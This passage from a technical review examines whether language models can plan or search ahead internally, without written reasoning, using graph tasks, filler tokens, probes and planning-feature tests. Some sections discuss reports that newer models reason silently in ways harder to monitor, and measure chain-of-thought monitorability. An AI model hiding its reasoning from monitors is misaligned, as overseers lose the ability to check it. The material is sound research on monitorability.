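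The gaps in the table are another reason for caution. At five steps, GPT-4o succeeded with ten branches but failed with four, and the larger Qwen 3 model succeeded with four and five but failed with two. A fixed limit on depth would not produce this pattern. Luck in training may decide whether a model near its limit finds the method, as it did for the diffusion models. If so, failing at a given depth does not show that the model could never learn to search that far.

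OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested the March 2026 version by prompting alone, with its reasoning switched off. Without examples in the prompt, the model's average skill fell from 0.96 at three steps to 0.86 at four, 0.46 at five and 0.19 at six. With three solved examples, it scored 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, beat chance at seven and failed at eight.

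Without examples, GPT-5.4 officially reaches five steps, because it did not pass the six-step test for any single number of branches. But each of those tests had only 100 items. Across all 500 items, the model answered about 207 correctly, while guessing would give about 138. The difference is more than seven standard deviations, so the model had some ability at six steps even without examples.

### What a score above chance implies

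Xu and colleagues argue that any performance above chance on this task must reflect multi-step planning. Two-branch graphs are the obvious test of that claim, because a model can pick the right branch there by ruling out the wrong one. Without its third branch, the example has two possible first steps, 12 and 25. The target, 9, is next to 18, but 12 leads to 4, so 12 is wrong and the answer must be 25. A model can reach this answer from the edges 18–9 and 12–4, which lie on different branches, without tracing either branch from end to end.

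A weaker form of the claim still holds. The model needs information from every level of the graph, because if it ignores the connections at any one level, both answers remain equally likely. But it may never trace the branch it chooses. It can also take fewer consecutive steps than the branch has edges, by looking up edges at both ends at once and then comparing the results. For longer branches, it could join stretches of path, as the networks in the previous section did. The ceiling of seven steps therefore refers to the length of the branches, which may be greater than the number of consecutive operations inside the network.

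Elimination helps with more than two branches as well. Suppose a model traces one randomly chosen branch outwards from the start, picks it if it ends at the target, and otherwise guesses among the rest. With *k* branches, its accuracy is

$$\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\cdot\frac1{k-1}=\frac2k,$$

twice the chance level, which gives a skill of 1/(*k* − 1). This is look-ahead along one line. The next table compares it with GPT-5.4's skill at six steps, with examples in the prompt.

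| | 2 branches | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing one branch outwards | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

With three or more branches, GPT-5.4 did better than it would have by tracing a single random branch, so that rule cannot explain its results. Tracing several branches might, since following three out of ten would give a skill of 0.33, close to the model's 0.36. But tracing back from the target with frequent errors could give a similar score, so an intermediate score is not enough to distinguish between the two methods.

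### Evidence of working backwards

For the small transformer, Xu and colleagues looked at attention from the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer. Their backtracking ratio is the share of that token's attention to edges that falls on the target's branch. Attention spread evenly over *k* branches gives a ratio of 1/*k*. On the four-step graphs that the network failed to solve, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, almost exactly 1/*k*. On three-step graphs that it solved, the ratio was well above 1/*k* when there were three or more branches. With four and five branches, early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the start.

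With two branches, the ratio stayed near one half even when the network succeeded, which the researchers attribute to elimination. But the measure covers only the last token, and much of the computation could happen at other tokens, as it does in path merging. High attention to a branch also doesn't prove that the answer depends on that branch. Activation patching could test this, but the study relied on attention patterns.

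The fine-tuned language models' mistakes provide a different kind of evidence. In the example, a model that answers 18 has found the right branch but named the wrong node on it. Such mistakes made up 95% of errors for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and a substantial share for the other fine-tuned models. They never appeared in models that were still guessing. A model that chose a neighbour of the start by elimination would not make this mistake, so these errors suggest backward chaining instead.

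The smallest of these language models may have learned to always take two steps back from the target. This would solve every three-step branch, the length it trained on, but on longer branches it would stop on the correct branch before reaching the first node. Other models cannot have learned a fixed number of steps, because they also solved branches shorter than the ones they trained on.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

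Most of the fine-tuned language models also did better than chance on branches longer than those in their training. After training on five-step graphs, the larger Qwen 3 model still beat chance at eight steps. *The Depth Ceiling* gives eight as the overall limit, although its detailed results show GPT-4o beating chance four steps beyond its training length, which would be nine steps. Yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than chance.

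Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it. These models can execute a strategy that works at seven steps, but they do not discover it when trained on seven-step problems. The limit for discovery is therefore lower than the limit for execution, and neither limit rules out that a different set of weights could do better.

Their experiment with written reasoning supports this. They trained the models to write the nodes from the target back to the first step, so that each new node needed only one look-up. The language models learned this within about 20 training updates, even with 20-step branches, where their average skill was at least 0.99. The small transformer also solved most 20-step graphs, but not those with ten branches. This is explicit search only in a loose sense, because the models write out a single path back from the target and none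 of the other branches.

The researchers then tried to get the small network to do the written steps internally by removing them from the training text one at a time. With two branches, where elimination is enough, the network came to solve six-step problems without writing anything, twice its previous limit. With three or more branches, its limit stayed at three steps.

Larger models can internalise far more steps of look-ahead when training supervises the steps directly. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that models tuned only on the answer could trace two or three steps back from the target (three to four in the count used here). Models whose training also covered each intermediate node managed 15 to 18, and up to 31 in a further test.

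### Why mixed depths give a different answer

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, networks trained on an even mix of depths could search up to 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute the contrast to this mix. In their account, a network learns to take a single step back from short problems, and each longer problem requires repeating that step once more. When a network trains on only one depth, learning part of the method doesn't improve its performance. The studies also differ in other ways, such as their use of masked attention and their supply of new training graphs. But when Frydenlund changed only the mix of sizes, on star graphs with masked attention, the task became learnable on a small scale.

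The mix of game lengths in training also affects how to interpret a success in a leaf-value game. If a model solves five-ply games after training on games of one to five plies, the shorter games have helped it learn the method, so its success is weaker evidence of what it would discover unaided.

Training on a mix of depths does not guarantee success. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained several versions of a four-layer transformer on graph problems of three to six steps and tested them on problems of seven to twelve steps. Each problem gave a start node and two candidates, only one of which could be reached from the start. The version that answered directly did fairly well at familiar depths but poorly at longer ones. It relied heavily on how many edges led into each candidate, because correct candidates tended to have fewer, although the problem generator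 was meant to rule out such clues.

Two other versions could compute for longer without writing anything, by feeding the vector from the network's last layer back in as input six times before answering. They were trained only on the final answer, yet they did best on long problems, and their activations tracked which nodes could be reached from the start in one step, two steps and so on.

Cheng and Zhang tested this causally by exchanging two edges at a chosen depth, which made the other candidate the right answer. They then copied one intermediate vector from the altered problem into a run on the original. In the version whose answer could draw only on the intermediate vectors, early vectors could switch the answer when the exchanged edges were near the start, while only later vectors could when the edges were further away. This is good evidence that the network had discovered how to search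 outwards from the start. But it needed several passes through the same layers to do so, so the finding does not show what kind of search a network can discover within a single forward pass.

### Training a model to look ahead

Latent look-ahead training also feeds vectors back into the network, but it specifies what they should represent. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues illustrate the need to look ahead with a small Sudoku in *Thinking into the Future* (2026). The first blank could be 1 or 3, but a later blank can only be 3, so the first must be 1. A model that fills in the blanks from left to right has to take the later one into account before it fills in the first.

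At a chosen point in the text, the model takes the vector from its last layer and appends it to the input as if it were another token, repeating this a set number of times. It is trained so that the first appended vector predicts the next token of the correct answer, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. In a final pass, all of these vectors can attend to one another, so the first prediction can change in light of the later ones. The model then writes only the first predicted token.

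The main experiments used two-layer transformers trained from scratch. The table shows accuracy as a percentage. The "pause" models had the same number of extra positions, each filled with a meaningless token.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA, choosing a reachable node | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
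| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Adding layers did not have the same effect. An ordinary 32-layer model reached 80% on the small Sudoku, while a two-layer look-ahead model using roughly the same computation reached 89%. Removing the training targets from the intermediate vectors lowered the look-ahead model's accuracy, but it still did better than a model trained the ordinary way. Both the extra computation and the training targets about later tokens therefore seem to contribute.

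The Sudoku results are the most convincing. The maze result amounts to six more correct mazes out of 200. ProsQA is harder to interpret because the edge-counting clue that Cheng and Zhang found comes from how ProsQA's graphs are built.

The method did little for models already trained in the ordinary way. It raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's score on school mathematics problems from 38% to 39% at one setting and left it at 37.9% at another. A small Qwen 2.5 model did not improve at Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that such models may already have learned some look-ahead, or may find it hard to learn the new behaviour so late.

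They did not test path-star graphs, although one of them, Bachmann, had helped devise the task. Like teacherless training, the method uses later tokens as targets before the model can see them, so it might well overcome the Clever Hans cheat. But it would do so by teaching the network what comes later, whereas the discovery limit in *The Depth Ceiling* concerns models that are not taught this.

### Models since GPT-5.4

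The limits of three to five steps apply to models that were at least one generation old when *The Depth Ceiling* appeared, and the limit of seven applies to GPT-5.4 as of March 2026. Later models may differ in architecture as well as size. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI built GPT-6 Astra, released around the beginning of September 2026, with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses rumours that the model is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times before producing a token.

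If the rumours are right, the depth of computation for each token no longer depends only on the number of layers. A looped model could also reuse one learned step at every depth. That might raise the limits on both discovery and execution. Nobody appears to have published path-star results for Astra or any other frontier model newer than GPT-5.4.

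## Comparing immediate answers with written reasoning

OpenAI does not publish the weights of models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, so outside researchers cannot probe or patch these models. They can still use a behavioural method, giving a model the same games under several conditions that vary how much reasoning it writes before answering, then comparing its scores. If the model names the right first move immediately after reading the game, any comparison of branches took place in its activations. If it succeeds only after writing several lines of reasoning, the writing helped.

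### What each condition allows

Suppose a 96-layer model receives the three-ply tree used earlier, with the final pairs (1, 8) and (7, 2) on the left and (6, 5) and (9, 4) on the right. Answering immediately and reasoning in writing differ in where the network can work on the game and in how many layers a calculation can pass through before the answer.

| Order of the text | Where the network can apply the rules | Longest chain of layers |
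|---|---|---|
| Rules, tree, answer | at the tree's tokens and after them | 96 |
| Tree, rules, answer | only after the tree | 96 |
| Rules, tree, 200 filler tokens, answer | at the tree's tokens and the filler | 96 |
| Rules, tree, 200 tokens of reasoning, answer | at the tree's tokens and the reasoning | 201 × 96 = 19,296 |

Filler tokens are text that stays the same whatever the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) compares answers given after rows of dots with immediate answers and with answers given after a chain of thought. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains how filler could help. Filler tokens can attend to the question before them, so the network can calculate at their positions, and the position that produces the answer can then use the results. This doesn't work if the filler comes before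 the question.

Filler tokens give the network more positions to compute at but no more consecutive steps, because their text is fixed and can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. In written reasoning, the model can write "8" after comparing 1 with 8, and that 8 enters the first layer as new input. The extra positions could still be useful in a game. Max has 128 possible plans in a five-ply tree, and in principle the network could check one plan at each of 128 filler tokens.

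The order of the rules and the tree matters because, under masked attention, a token cannot use information from later tokens. If the prompt first states that Min moves second and Max last, the model can already store an 8 at the bracket that closes the pair (1, 8). If that sentence comes after the tree, the computation at the bracket can't depend on it. Reversing the last two turns also changes the answer, making the right-hand side the better choice. A network could prepare for either order by storing both the larger and the smaller number of each pair, so the test works best when the rules can't be predicted from the earlier text.

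Repeating the whole problem removes this handicap because the tokens of the second copy can attend to everything in the first, including rules that came after the tree.

### An early test without a tree

Alex Mallen ran a comparison of this kind in 2024 with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each candidate consisted of an index and a shuffled list of digits, and its value was the digit at that index, counting from 0. The models had to pick the candidate with the highest value, as in this example:

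| Candidate | Index | List | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

The prompt did not show the last column. In one condition, the models explained their reasoning before answering. In the other two, they answered with a single letter, and the instructions came before the list in one and after it in the other. Mallen describes the version with the instructions last as search "from memory", because a model is unlikely to have looked up the digits it needs before processing the instructions.

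GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did much better with written reasoning. Without it, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether or not the instructions came first. GPT-4-turbo had some success when they did, but neither model could do the task from memory.

Mallen also ran a baseline that showed the models one candidate and asked only for its value. When the instructions came last, GPT-4-turbo did poorly even on this, and worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. It may therefore have failed the full task either because it could not compare several remembered candidates or because it could not look up a single digit from memory, and so had no values to compare. Distinguishing these explanations would require a task in which the model can compute each value from memory.

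The experiment took a day, and Mallen did little to tune the prompts. The scores also measure different things. For written reasoning, the score was the share of correct conclusions, while for immediate answers it was the probability the model assigned to the right letter relative to the other candidates.

This task also has no tree. Each value depends on one line of the prompt and no opponent replies, so the task is in effect a one-ply game in which the value of each ending takes some work to compute. GPT-4-turbo's partial success is evidence that it could compute several values internally and pick the highest. To back up values through a tree, it would also have to use such results in a further comparison.

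Mallen also gives a mechanistic reason, credited to the researcher Fabien Roger, to expect trouble with search from memory. Each layer runs once at a given token position, on one vector, so the network needs three copies of the relevant circuit in its weights to compute the values of three candidates in parallel at that position. If each candidate has its own position, one copy is enough, because a layer applies the same weights at every position.

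Even when the instructions come last, the model can compute at more than one position, because the instructions take up several tokens. But the network would have to learn to assign candidates to unrelated tokens. In one variant, Mallen's prompt ended with the words "pair A, pair B, pair C" and told the model to work out each pair's value at the matching name. A looped transformer, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, could instead run the same weights on one candidate in the first loop and on another in the second.

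### What newer models do with filler

Filler did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, according to *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, but it does help many later models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 problems per task, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, or about 200 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

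| Model | Arithmetic, at once | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, at once | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

The arithmetic task is closer to a game tree than the multiplication task is. Each problem nests five to seven operations, so the outer ones need the results of the inner ones, much as in value backup. But the model only evaluates one expression and never chooses between moves. The multiplication task used four-digit numbers, whose products have seven or eight digits. Answers that long usually take several tokens, and each token becomes input for the next, so even an "immediate" answer typically takes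 more than one forward pass.

Some evidence suggests that models use filler text to work on the question. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%. Putting the same words before the problem raised it only to 73.4%, a gain within the margin of error. Removing the sentence that told the model about the filler made no difference, so the model was not just responding to an instruction to think harder.

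Higher accuracy with filler tokens is not enough, however, to show that a model used them to calculate. When Baherwani and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen3-235B on multiplication without solved examples in the prompt, adding counting as filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. They then blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model could no longer work on the question at those positions, and accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that the filler may have helped by shifting attention or token positions instead.

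Another task asked how many variables a piece of code assigns. Linear probes decoded the answer from the filler with 70% accuracy when it was a list of animal names and 55% when it was Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. Animal names also improved the model's answers more, but the probes don't show that the model used the information they decoded.

They also speculate that filler could support a form of internal search. After reinforcement learning with filler, Qwen3-235B was more likely to get a problem right at least once in eight attempts, but hardly more likely to get it right in any one attempt. They suggest that the network may hold several candidate answers at once during the filler. But more varied answers across separate attempts would produce the same pattern, and they have no direct evidence that the candidates coexist inside the network. They propose testing this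 by saving the activations at the filler tokens and drawing many answers from that single saved state.

Repeating the problem can help as much as filler. Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 experiments Baherwani and colleagues built on, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on about 900 fairly easy competition math problems. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% with either filler or several repetitions of the problem. Repetition helped weaker models more reliably than filler did. Greenblatt cautions that the gain may be limited to arithmetic, which even the word problems contained.

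### Measuring the limit in human time

Another approach estimates how hard a problem can be before a model needs written reasoning to solve it. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved half of the problems that it estimated would take such a student around 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt found that the estimated time at which models solve half of the problems had been doubling every nine months.

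More recent models are well beyond that. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports tests of frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. If that limit doubled every nine months, the increase would have taken about two years.

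Pretraining seems to account for part of this growth. Researchers usually measure its quality by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the model pretraining produces, has lower perplexity. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated. If the ability comes with better text prediction, a model can acquire it without any training aimed at hidden reasoning, and failures by older models are weak evidence about current ones.

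The time a problem takes a person does not indicate how many plies a model can search without writing. A problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to find, while a model that has seen similar problems may recognise the idea at once. Conversely, GPT-5.4 failed on eight-step path-star graphs, which a person with a pencil can trace quickly. The recent results make it more plausible that a frontier model could back up values in a small tree without writing, but only a test on trees can show whether it does.

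### Controls

Many current models write reasoning that the user never sees, which invalidates an immediate-answer condition. The experimenter therefore has to switch this reasoning off and, where the provider reports how many tokens the model generated, check the count. Telling a model not to reason is not enough. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the filler itself and then answer, it wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its replies to arithmetic problems.

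Discarding those replies introduces a bias, because models tend to break the rule on harder problems. The remaining replies were 67% correct. When the researchers instead supplied the filler and began the reply with "Answer:", the model almost never reasoned in text and scored 57%. Some providers, including Claude Opus 4.6's, don't let users begin the reply. That model's apparent 30-point gain from filler on arithmetic is probably due in large part to this bias, which may also inflate GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores.

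Limiting the answer to a single token, such as "left" or "A", stops the model from reasoning inside its reply.

The prompts being compared must use the same games and solved examples, and differ only in the condition under test. Filler can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to its ability to calculate. Qwen3.5-397B got 91% of multiplication problems right without filler but almost none after a list of animal names, because it abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. The kinds of filler that hurt Qwen3-235B most without solved examples helped it most when the prompt included ten, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

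Component skills need their own tests, as Mallen's baseline shows. For the leaf-value game, these include reading which endings belong to which branch, taking the larger or smaller of two numbers, and solving a two-ply game. Small weaknesses add up. The three-ply tree has seven decision points, and a model that gets each comparison right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all seven right in only

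$$0.9^7\approx 48\%$$

of trees. Such a model would look poor at search even though it carried out every stage of value backup. The tests should use the same condition as the game, since a model may be able to compare two numbers in writing but not from memory.

### What a gap between conditions can show

If these controls are in place and a model does better with written reasoning than with immediate answers, the written steps helped, but not necessarily with search. In the two-ply game from earlier, picking the side with the higher average agrees with minimax in 83% of games. A model that guesses when it must answer immediately, but adds up the values of each side's endings when it can write, would improve from 50% to 83% without considering Min's reply. It could also improve by copying the tree into a clearer layout, or by following a single line of play to its end.

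Comparing reasoning with filler text tests whether the content of the reasoning matters. If filler raises the score as much as reasoning does, the content may not matter. If only reasoning helps, the model probably needs the extra consecutive steps or the intermediate results it has written down. That alone wouldn't show that the model searches ahead, because a shortcut such as adding up endings also produces intermediate results.

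Leaf swaps are more informative than accuracy here. An experimenter can measure *D*, the difference in how often the model changes its move after relevant and irrelevant edits, separately in each condition. Idealised models would produce these patterns on the worked tree:

| What the model does | *D*, at once | *D*, filler | *D*, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up endings, more accurately in writing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
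| Backs up values only in writing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Backs up values internally, but needs extra positions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backs up values while reading the tree | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first model might show a large accuracy gap on randomly drawn trees, but its *D* would still be zero. Real models will fall between these rows, and a high *D* must still be accompanied by correct answers.

Similar accuracy with and without written reasoning is as ambiguous as a gap between the two. A model may use the same shortcut in both conditions, or the games may be so easy that it scores near 100% either way. Even a model that succeeds without writing may not rely on its internal method when it can write, so its immediate success doesn't show how it reaches its answer in the reasoning condition.

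Reading a model's written reasoning helps to distinguish a sum from a minimax calculation. But the model may have chosen its move before it wrote the first line, in which case even a complete minimax calculation could be a justification added afterwards. To find out whether the move depends on the written branches, an experimenter has to alter or delete them and see whether the move changes.

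## Looking for untaken branches in a language model's hidden states

Editing a prompt shows what a model's choice depends on, but not what the model computed about the moves it rejected. In the three-ply tree from earlier sections, the left side is worth 7 and the right side 6. A network could choose left by comparing the two values, which requires it to represent the 6, or by checking only whether the left side is worth more than 6.5, which does not.

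Researchers look for untaken branches in the hidden states, which are the activations at each layer and token. Finding one would show that the network represented an alternative, but not that it used the alternative or compared it with the branch it took.

### Turning activations into codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* applies this idea to graphs with more than one correct answer. The researchers trained transformers with the design of the smallest GPT-3 to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The network could write either of two correct paths of equal length, and every graph also contained at least one decoy, which left node 1 but ended somewhere else. If the network wrote 1, 11, 8, 2, for example, the researchers asked whether its activations before it wrote anything had also contained information about the other correct path, 1, 17, 13, 2.

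For the shorter paths, the activations from a single prompt come to about 590,000 numbers. The researchers trained a separate network to replace them with one of 256 codes, chosen so that a decoder could reconstruct the original numbers as well as possible. They made further codes for the paths and for the activations at individual tokens. The codes have no assigned meaning. What matters is how often particular codes occur together, which mutual information measures:

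$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here *p(a,b)* is the share of examples in which the first code is *a* and the second is *b*. The result is in bits and is zero if the codes are unrelated.

Suppose the prompt's activations have only two possible codes, and the unused correct path runs through either node 17 or node 19:

| | Through 17 | Through 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
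| Code 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each code and each path occurs half the time, so unrelated codes would put 0.25 in every cell. The mutual information is

$$2(0.4)\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}+2(0.1)\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx 0.28$$

bits, out of a possible 1. If the cells for a decoy were 0.3 and 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0.1, the same sum would give 0.03 bits.

The researchers preferred this measure to probes because a probe's score also depends on how hard its target is to predict. For example, a probe makes no errors on a target that is always zero, even though the activations share no information with it. To test the measure, they constructed pairs of variables with known mutual information and attached real activations to each value. The codes gave the correct ranking in every version of the test. However, the compression is severe, with a typical reconstruction error for the short paths of 75% of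 the size of the original activations. Information missing from the code may therefore still be in the network.

### How far ahead the computation reaches

The horizon measure compares a summary code of what the network computed while reading the prompt with one of the last-layer activations behind a token it wrote later. The researchers divide each value by the largest in the series, so the measure shows how the connection changes with distance.

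In the grammar task, where the network continues strings that follow artificial rules, the value for a token ten places further on was about a fifth of the value for the next token. The value fell just as rapidly in a network more than twice as large. In the path-finding task, the value did not decline steadily. On the short paths, the early activations had more in common with the decision about the second intermediate node than with the one about the first. The researchers suggest that the network may work backwards from the goal, which is next to the second node.

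They also compared ordinary next-token training with multi-token training, in which extra output layers learn to predict the next four tokens in the grammar task and the next two on the graphs. Multi-token training slightly slowed the decline in the grammar task and made the values slightly more even on the long paths, but overall they found no consistent difference between the two methods.

For natural text, the study instead measured where in an eight-layer network the information about the next token lies. The last layers and the most recent 16 tokens were the most informative, and most of what those 16 tokens contributed came from the final one. Earlier text still carried some information. The study did not look for unused continuations in natural text, where no list of the valid ones exists.

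A network that never looks ahead could also produce the path-finding result. Suppose it reads the graph and then looks up the edges again before writing each node. The edges shape both its early activations and its later decisions, so the codes for the two will share information even though the early computation did nothing to prepare those decisions. The researchers do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

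### Information about the unused path

To measure branch awareness, the researchers took the graphs the network had solved. They divided the information its early activations carried about the unused correct path by the information those activations carried about a decoy. In the numerical example, this ratio would be almost 10. A ratio of 1 would mean the activations carried equal information about both.

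| Nodes between start and goal | Training | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | next-token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 2 | multi-token | 6.29 | 88% |
| 4 | next-token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 4 | multi-token | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. The paths have no intermediate nodes in common, so overlap between them cannot explain this.

The researchers stress that their values can be compared only within one setting, because they depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards. In the table, one code stood for the whole path when paths were short, but for long paths the researchers averaged the information about individual nodes. The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 therefore reflects a change in the measure as well as a harder task. The ratio also doesn't show how much information is involved. In the numerical example it is almost 10, although the code provides only 0.28 bits about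 the unused path.

A network could produce a ratio above 1 without comparing the two correct paths. For example, it could mark every node on a route to the goal, then move to the lowest-numbered marked neighbour of the start. Its activations would contain both correct paths but not the decoys. On the short paths, a single look-up of the goal's neighbours could be enough to raise the ratio above 1. The goal has exactly two neighbours in these graphs, the last intermediate nodes of the two correct paths, so a network that records them has information about half of the unused path.

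Both correct paths are also equally good, so the task gives the network no reason to compare them.

### Preparation or by-product

Information about later tokens may also be present because it helps with the current one. This is what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, and they use myopic training to separate it from pre-caching, which serves only later tokens. Let *ℓ<sub>j</sub>* be the error in the prediction made at position *j*, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* the weights as the network uses them at position *i*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to

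$$\sum_{i\le j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

which includes the effect of each computation on all later errors. Myopic training keeps only the terms where *i* = *j*. The network can still read its earlier activations, but training no longer improves them for the benefit of later tokens.

Their artificial task shows what the missing terms do. The network reads a series of random numbers. In one version, it usually has to repeat the current number, but one time in ten it must instead add up a sine function of the previous ten numbers. An ordinary two-layer network computed the sine of each number in its first layer, even though this didn't help with the current answer, and its second layer added up the stored results. Without those stored results, the myopic network would have had to compute ten sines at once, which helps explain its much higher loss.

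On natural language, a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for one that could not use earlier tokens. Myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues also froze the ordinary network's activations at earlier tokens and trained a second network to use them only to predict the next token. This lowered the loss by 0.02, so the ordinary network had given up very little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones. The wider gap in larger models is harder to interpret because those models had already had ordinary training before the experiment.

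Later work has shown that useful preparation doesn't always fit this division. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested Qwen 3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Suppressing features for the coming noun made a correct "an" less likely. The "accountant" feature helps to predict the next word, "an", so it would count as a breadcrumb. But it also represents a later word and shapes the text leading up to it, which fits the study's definition of planning.

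Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. When the researchers steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the second line often ended with it, but the words before the rhyme did not make it any easier to end the line that way.

In the leaf-value game, by contrast, storing an 8 at the bracket that closes the pair (1, 8) is pre-caching, because it does not help predict the next symbol of the prompt. But it requires only one comparison and no choice of first move. Myopic training can show whether a network prepares results in advance, but not whether it compares branches.

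### Criteria for planning and improvising

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, propose a causal test. They extract features with sparse autoencoders and count a feature as planning for a later word if it meets two conditions:

- The feature encodes the word. When the researchers map the feature directly onto the vocabulary, the word is among the highest-scoring candidates.
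- Subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes that word from the output.

If a feature encodes a word but affects the output only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising. The test is inconclusive if the word is already in the prompt, because the feature may be active for that reason alone. It is also inconclusive if subtracting the feature produces gibberish, because the intervention may have broken the model instead of removing a plan.

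Nainani and colleagues applied the test to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They began with the couplet about the carrot, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme. Gemma completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, so the model improvised a valid rhyme.

They then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. It labeled 13 as planning and 11 as improvising, and gave no clear label to the rest. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. When it wrote a comma after the name of the list, features for a later "1", the index of the second element, were already active. Subtracting those features made the model close the bracket instead, so it never specified what to sort by.

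The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvising tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It often planned too, though sometimes towards the wrong word, so Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The evidence is weak because there were few tasks and the researchers had selected ones that the tuned model could solve. The planning tasks may also have been harder than the improvising ones.

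One of the base model's failures involved two competing plans. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, given by *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6. Features for the "2" in this formula and for a minus sign from an incorrect formula were both active, and the model wrote the incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had behaved similarly on the couplet. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line, and suppressing those for "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "habit".

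In both cases, the model output an option that it had represented but not originally chosen. However, it might have generated the second option afresh once the first was unavailable. Suppressing both would test this. If the stored "habit" features matter, Haiku should then have to use a third rhyme. Even if they do, the model may simply output the more strongly active option without computing where either one leads.

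These criteria don't apply to the leaf-value game. Its answer is a single token, so there are no intermediate tokens to change. The prompt also contains every move already.

### Present but unused

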